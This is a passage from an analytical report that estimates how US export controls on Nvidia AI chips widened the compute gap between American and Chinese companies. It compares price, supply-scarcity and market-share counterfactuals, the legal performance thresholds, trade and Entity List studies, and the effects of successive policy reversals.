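At the prices Huawei quoted two months earlier, the average would be 1.5 to 1.7. The project's 60% is therefore a fair estimate, at least for the chips that Chinese companies had acquired by the end of 2025. The premium on new purchases is probably higher now, because American buyers have moved to chips with more computing power per dollar.

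### If the restrictions also changed Chinese spending

The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would have spent the same amount with or without the restrictions. Without them, companies might have spent less because they could have met their needs more cheaply, or more because cheaper and better chips would have made more projects worthwhile.

| Chinese spending without the restrictions | Gap without them | Gap with them | Effect |
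|---|---|---|---|
| 20% lower | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.3 times as wide |
| Unchanged | 4.0 | 6.4 | 1.6 times as wide |
| 50% higher | 2.7 | 6.4 | 2.4 times as wide |
| Twice as high | 2.0 | 6.4 | 3.2 times as wide |

Tencent's experience suggests that spending would have been higher without the restrictions, at least in 2025. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, Alibaba warned that it might reduce its capital spending, which also suggests that the restrictions lower spending.

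However, doubling would have been hard to pay for. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that Alibaba's free cash flow was already minus 34.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, and that it had raised HK$80 billion from investors in August to fund its AI plans. An increase of up to 50% seems more realistic, which would put the effect of the restrictions between 1.6 and 2.4.

### If chips were scarce

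Unrestricted sales to China would not have immediately increased the supply of chips. McGuire says Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so some of the chips China would have bought would otherwise have gone to other buyers. The table shows how this affects the calculation, assuming that any chips China gained would have come from American buyers. It counts the compute that Chinese companies actually bought as 1 unit.

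| | United States | China | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the restrictions | 6.4 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Free sales, plenty of chips | 6.4 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Free sales, fixed supply, highest bidder buys | 5.9 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Free sales, fixed supply, half of China's extra orders filled | 6.1 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

If everyone pays the same price and budgets stay fixed, a chip shortage leaves the ratio at 4, because each country gets chips in proportion to its spending. But the shortage makes the restrictions more valuable to the United States in absolute terms, since every chip China does not get goes to an American company.

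If Nvidia would have served its largest American customers first, the restrictions widened the gap by a factor of only about 1.4, because Chinese companies would have had to wait for chips even with the money to buy them. Both fixed-supply rows in the table treat all chips as coming from one source. Some of Huawei's chips come from other factories, so unrestricted sales would have taken somewhat fewer chips from American buyers than the table suggests.

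### If China had kept its share of Nvidia's sales

Another way to estimate the loss is to calculate what Chinese companies would have bought if they had kept their earlier share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia had shipped about 11.5 million H100e of chips outside China by October 2025.

- At 19%, its share in the first year of controls, China would have received 11.5 × 0.19 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 2.7 million H100e.
- At 13%, it would have received 11.5 × 0.13 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 1.7 million.

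Chinese companies legally bought only about 0.4 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia. The 13% figure allows for the American boom, which would have reduced China's share even without the restrictions.

These companies also turned to other sources. If they had been free to buy from Nvidia, they would have had little reason to smuggle, and less reason to buy from Huawei or rent in Malaysia. If they had not smuggled but had still acquired all the Chinese chips and rentals they have now, their total would be 3.7 to 4.6 million H100e, or 1.3 to 1.6 times the 2.84 million they actually used. With only half as many Chinese chips and rentals, the total would be 2.7 to 3.7 million, which ranges from slightly below the actual figure to 1.3 times as much.

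This method gives a smaller effect than the price calculation because it counts the workarounds as replacements for lost purchases. But it leaves out the cost of the workarounds, and money a company spends on smugglers' margins cannot pay for anything else.

### Three million H200s

McGuire's scenario for the Council on Foreign Relations starts from the decision to allow H200 sales and assumes that Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. He estimates that these sales would equal about 9% and 3% of the computing power Nvidia produces in those years. Chinese companies would then acquire more compute in 2026 than China's own factories could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029, even if Huawei met his generous forecast.

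He divides the chips equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance. Each would get 750,000 in the first year, enough for a data centre nearly three times as powerful as xAI's original Colossus, which was the largest in operation when he wrote.

Three million H200s would have more than doubled Chinese companies' compute but would not have closed the gap with the United States. If American compute grew 3.3-fold in 2026, in line with the world total, Chinese companies would have had to add about 6.5 million H100e to hold the ratio of American to Chinese compute at 5. The H200s would have supplied less than half of that.

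The scenario's main weakness is that McGuire chose the number of chips instead of estimating demand. At $22,000 to $30,000 each, 3 million H200s would cost $66 billion to $90 billion. Alibaba and Tencent together would spend about $79 billion in a year at their latest quarterly rate, which also has to cover buildings, networks and ordinary servers.

McGuire also called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Beijing then held back the better chips too. The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong are a fifth of his figure. His scenario is best read as an upper limit on what a change in American policy alone could have done in 2026.

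### The ceiling set by the legal thresholds

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compares the best Nvidia chip available in the United States with the best one Nvidia could legally sell to China under each set of rules, using the regulations' own performance score.

| Rules | Best legal chip | Performance gap with the B300 | Gap per dollar |
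|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 thresholds, had they remained in force | H800 | 3.54 | Not given |
| Thresholds in force in 2025 | H20 | 23.6 | 5.16 |
| After approval of the H200 | H200 | 3.54 | 2.57 |

The gap is the same for the H800 and the H200 because both have the same score as the H100. The gap is larger than the H100e ratio of about 2.5 because the score uses each chip's best number format, and the B300 is especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic.

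A fixed threshold becomes stricter every year as chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. If the performance score rises at that rate and the H200 remains the best legal chip, the 3.54-fold gap will grow to about ninefold in two years.

This method isolates the effect of the rules from everything else, including the American investment boom. Its main weakness is that it compares single chips. A Chinese lab can buy more of a weaker chip, so the gap per dollar better measures its loss. Even that measure omits memory bandwidth, and the H20 has half as much as the B300. Del Sozzo and colleagues also assume that the controls work and that companies not covered by them sell no comparable chip, though they acknowledge that Chinese users can rent better chips abroad.

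### Studies that compare affected and unaffected companies or products

Economists usually separate a policy's effect from other trends by comparing the affected group with a similar one that the policy did not touch. That is difficult here because the chip rules applied to every lab in China on the same day, and American labs are a poor comparison because their spending was surging. The available studies therefore compare products or companies other than AI labs.

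*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) comes closest to estimating what China would have had without the restrictions. It uses monthly trade data from 2017 to August 2024 for 32 types of product in the semiconductor supply chain, and simultaneously compares trade before and after the rules, China with other destinations, and controlled with uncontrolled products.

effect = (change in controlled exports to China − change in controlled exports elsewhere) − (the same difference for uncontrolled products)

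One estimate is that the controls reduced US chip exports to China by about 21%. Its standard error implies a 95% range from a 39% fall to no change. A second method, which excludes months with no exports, gives a 36% fall.

Neither figure measures AI compute. The trade categories mix AI chips with many ordinary ones, and they omit finished servers, which contain many of the AI chips that cross borders. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they may never appear as US exports. According to the same study, Taiwan's chip exports to China fell by 26%. Timing is another problem, because US chip exports to China began to fall in the second half of 2021, a year before the main controls.

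Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) studied the Entity List, a US blacklist that requires a licence for almost any American product a listed company buys, in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*. They compared Chinese companies, before and after they were listed, with similar companies that were not on the list. Listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%.

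Those effects are large, but the blacklist is much broader than the chip rules, and most of the companies on it do not develop AI models. Albertson and colleagues also had enough data for only 149 of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms. They required three years of accounts after listing, so their sample would exclude any company that collapsed quickly.

An older rule offers a better comparison group. In 2006 the US government proposed controls on 77 categories of goods with possible military uses in China, then removed 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the controlled goods with those that had imported only goods from the 18 exempted categories.

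Imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries, so other foreign suppliers replaced only some of the lost trade. The affected companies also raised their research spending by 49% and applied for 41% more patents. Their Chinese suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the controlled goods.

However, when the government chose which goods to exempt, it considered whether China could buy them elsewhere, so the goods it kept on the list were probably harder to replace. Turning a patent into a finished chip also takes much more work, and few goods are as hard to make as an advanced AI processor.

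The remaining studies say less about compute:

- Crosignani, Silva and colleagues compared American suppliers that the controls affected with others that they did not. They found significant costs to the affected suppliers and strategic responses by Chinese companies, but the design measures the suppliers' losses, not China's.
- The rise in copying of open AI projects that Jin and colleagues found around US policy dates was 0.143 copies a week per project in China and 0.012 in the United States. Open models were also improving at the time, so the rules may not have caused the difference.
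- *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, a conference paper presented in April 2026, reports that AI benchmark scores rose after successive restrictions on Nvidia's chips. Scores were rising everywhere, so this does not show that the restrictions helped or failed to hurt.

A more useful study would compare Chinese AI companies that depended to different degrees on the restricted chips, for example those that had bought large stocks before a rule took effect and those that had not. It would need chip counts for each company, which hardly any Chinese company publishes.

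### The policy reversals as tests

Washington has tightened and loosened its rules several times, but something else changed each time. This makes it hard to test whether the controls matter by checking whether Chinese purchases fell after each tightening and recovered after each loosening.

| Change in the rules | What happened next | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022, tightened | Legal purchases rose | Nvidia sold the A800 and H800 instead |
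| October 2023, tightened | China's share of world compute fell sharply | American spending accelerated |
| April 2025, tightened | H20 sales stopped | Smuggled and rented chips replaced some of them |
| January 2026, loosened | Few H200s reached Chinese companies | Beijing restricted imports |
| November 2026, tightened | Too early to tell | Tencent had paid for computing in advance |

The first round of controls looked harmless because Chinese companies could buy substitute chips such as the H800. In April 2023 Tencent estimated that systems using the H800 would cut the training time for its largest AI model from 11 days to four, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New US Export Controls Not Having Major Impact on China AI Sector* (2023), which summarises a Reuters report. An analyst in Shanghai said some Chinese AI companies saw the controls as small and manageable. But IFP points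 out that the H800 was on sale for only about seven months before the US blocked it, so a study that stopped in mid-2023 would have missed most of the effect.

Stockpiling has the opposite effect and makes a rule look more powerful than it is. Suppose a company normally buys 100 chips a quarter, hears that a ban is coming, and buys 180 in the last quarter before it. The next quarter it can get only 20, from smugglers. Its quarterly purchases have fallen by 89%, but over the two quarters it has bought 200 chips, as many as usual. The loss appears only later, when the stockpile runs out or becomes obsolete.

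Chinese companies seem to stock up when they expect export restrictions. The AI Futures Project attributes DeepSeek's early success partly to a large purchase of chips just before restrictions took effect. Bonnet and colleagues found that after the American controls, exports of chip-making equipment to China from other major producers rose by 66%, and those from the European Union rose by 139%. They think fear of further restrictions was one reason.

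Tencent's prepayments will distort any early study of the November 2026 rule. James Mitchell told investors that these payments would now fall, so a comparison of the company's spending before and after November would show a drop even if the rule had no effect.

Alibaba's reduced target for cloud growth, 30% to 45%, is closer to a direct estimate. If growth would have stayed at the latest quarter's 53% without these problems, the target implies 5% to 15% less cloud revenue next year. This estimate relies on an interested party's revenue forecast, but it at least compares that forecast with a stated alternative.

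The January 2026 loosening cannot show whether American controls were still limiting Chinese purchases, because Beijing's import curbs replaced them. The October 2023 tightening is still the most informative of the five policy changes, because the American boom cannot explain why the H20 was poor value for money.

### Large, small or temporary

Those who think the controls have a large effect claim that compute is the only important part of AI in which China is clearly behind. McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and that chips therefore account for the American lead. The AI Futures Project expects weak enforcement to leave the United States with a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks almost to nothing by 2030, and strong enforcement to give it a large lead that lasts until 2035 or beyond.

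Del Sozzo and colleagues accept that the controls make compute harder and more expensive to get in the short term, but see little evidence that such gaps last. Their main example is Britain's ban on exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop rival industries from growing in the United States and continental Europe. They also point out that restrictions give Chinese companies a strong incentive to develop alternatives. They expect investment in research to protect a technological lead better than export controls do.

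The textile example is a weak guide to timing. An advanced lithography machine is much harder to copy than a spinning frame. Del Sozzo and colleagues themselves cite McGuire's projection that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia by 2027. But Liu and colleagues' findings support the broader point that companies respond to controls by doing more research, and that this response grows over several years.

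Chinese executives expect the pressure to ease around 2028. Tencent's Martin Lau predicts that the controls will speed up China's chip industry. Eddie Wu has kept Alibaba's target of $100 billion in external cloud revenue by 2030, and expects cloud growth to return to 50% or more by 2028 as the company's own chip unit increases production. Both men have reasons to reassure investors, and no Chinese company yet makes the high-bandwidth memory required for AI chips in volume.

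Even if they are right about 2028, the two sides could disagree about whether the restrictions had worked. The AI Futures Project expected the most important advances in AI to come in 2027 and 2028, so a delay until 2028 would cover much of the period it cares about. It conceded that China will be in a strong position if those advances do not come until the 2030s.
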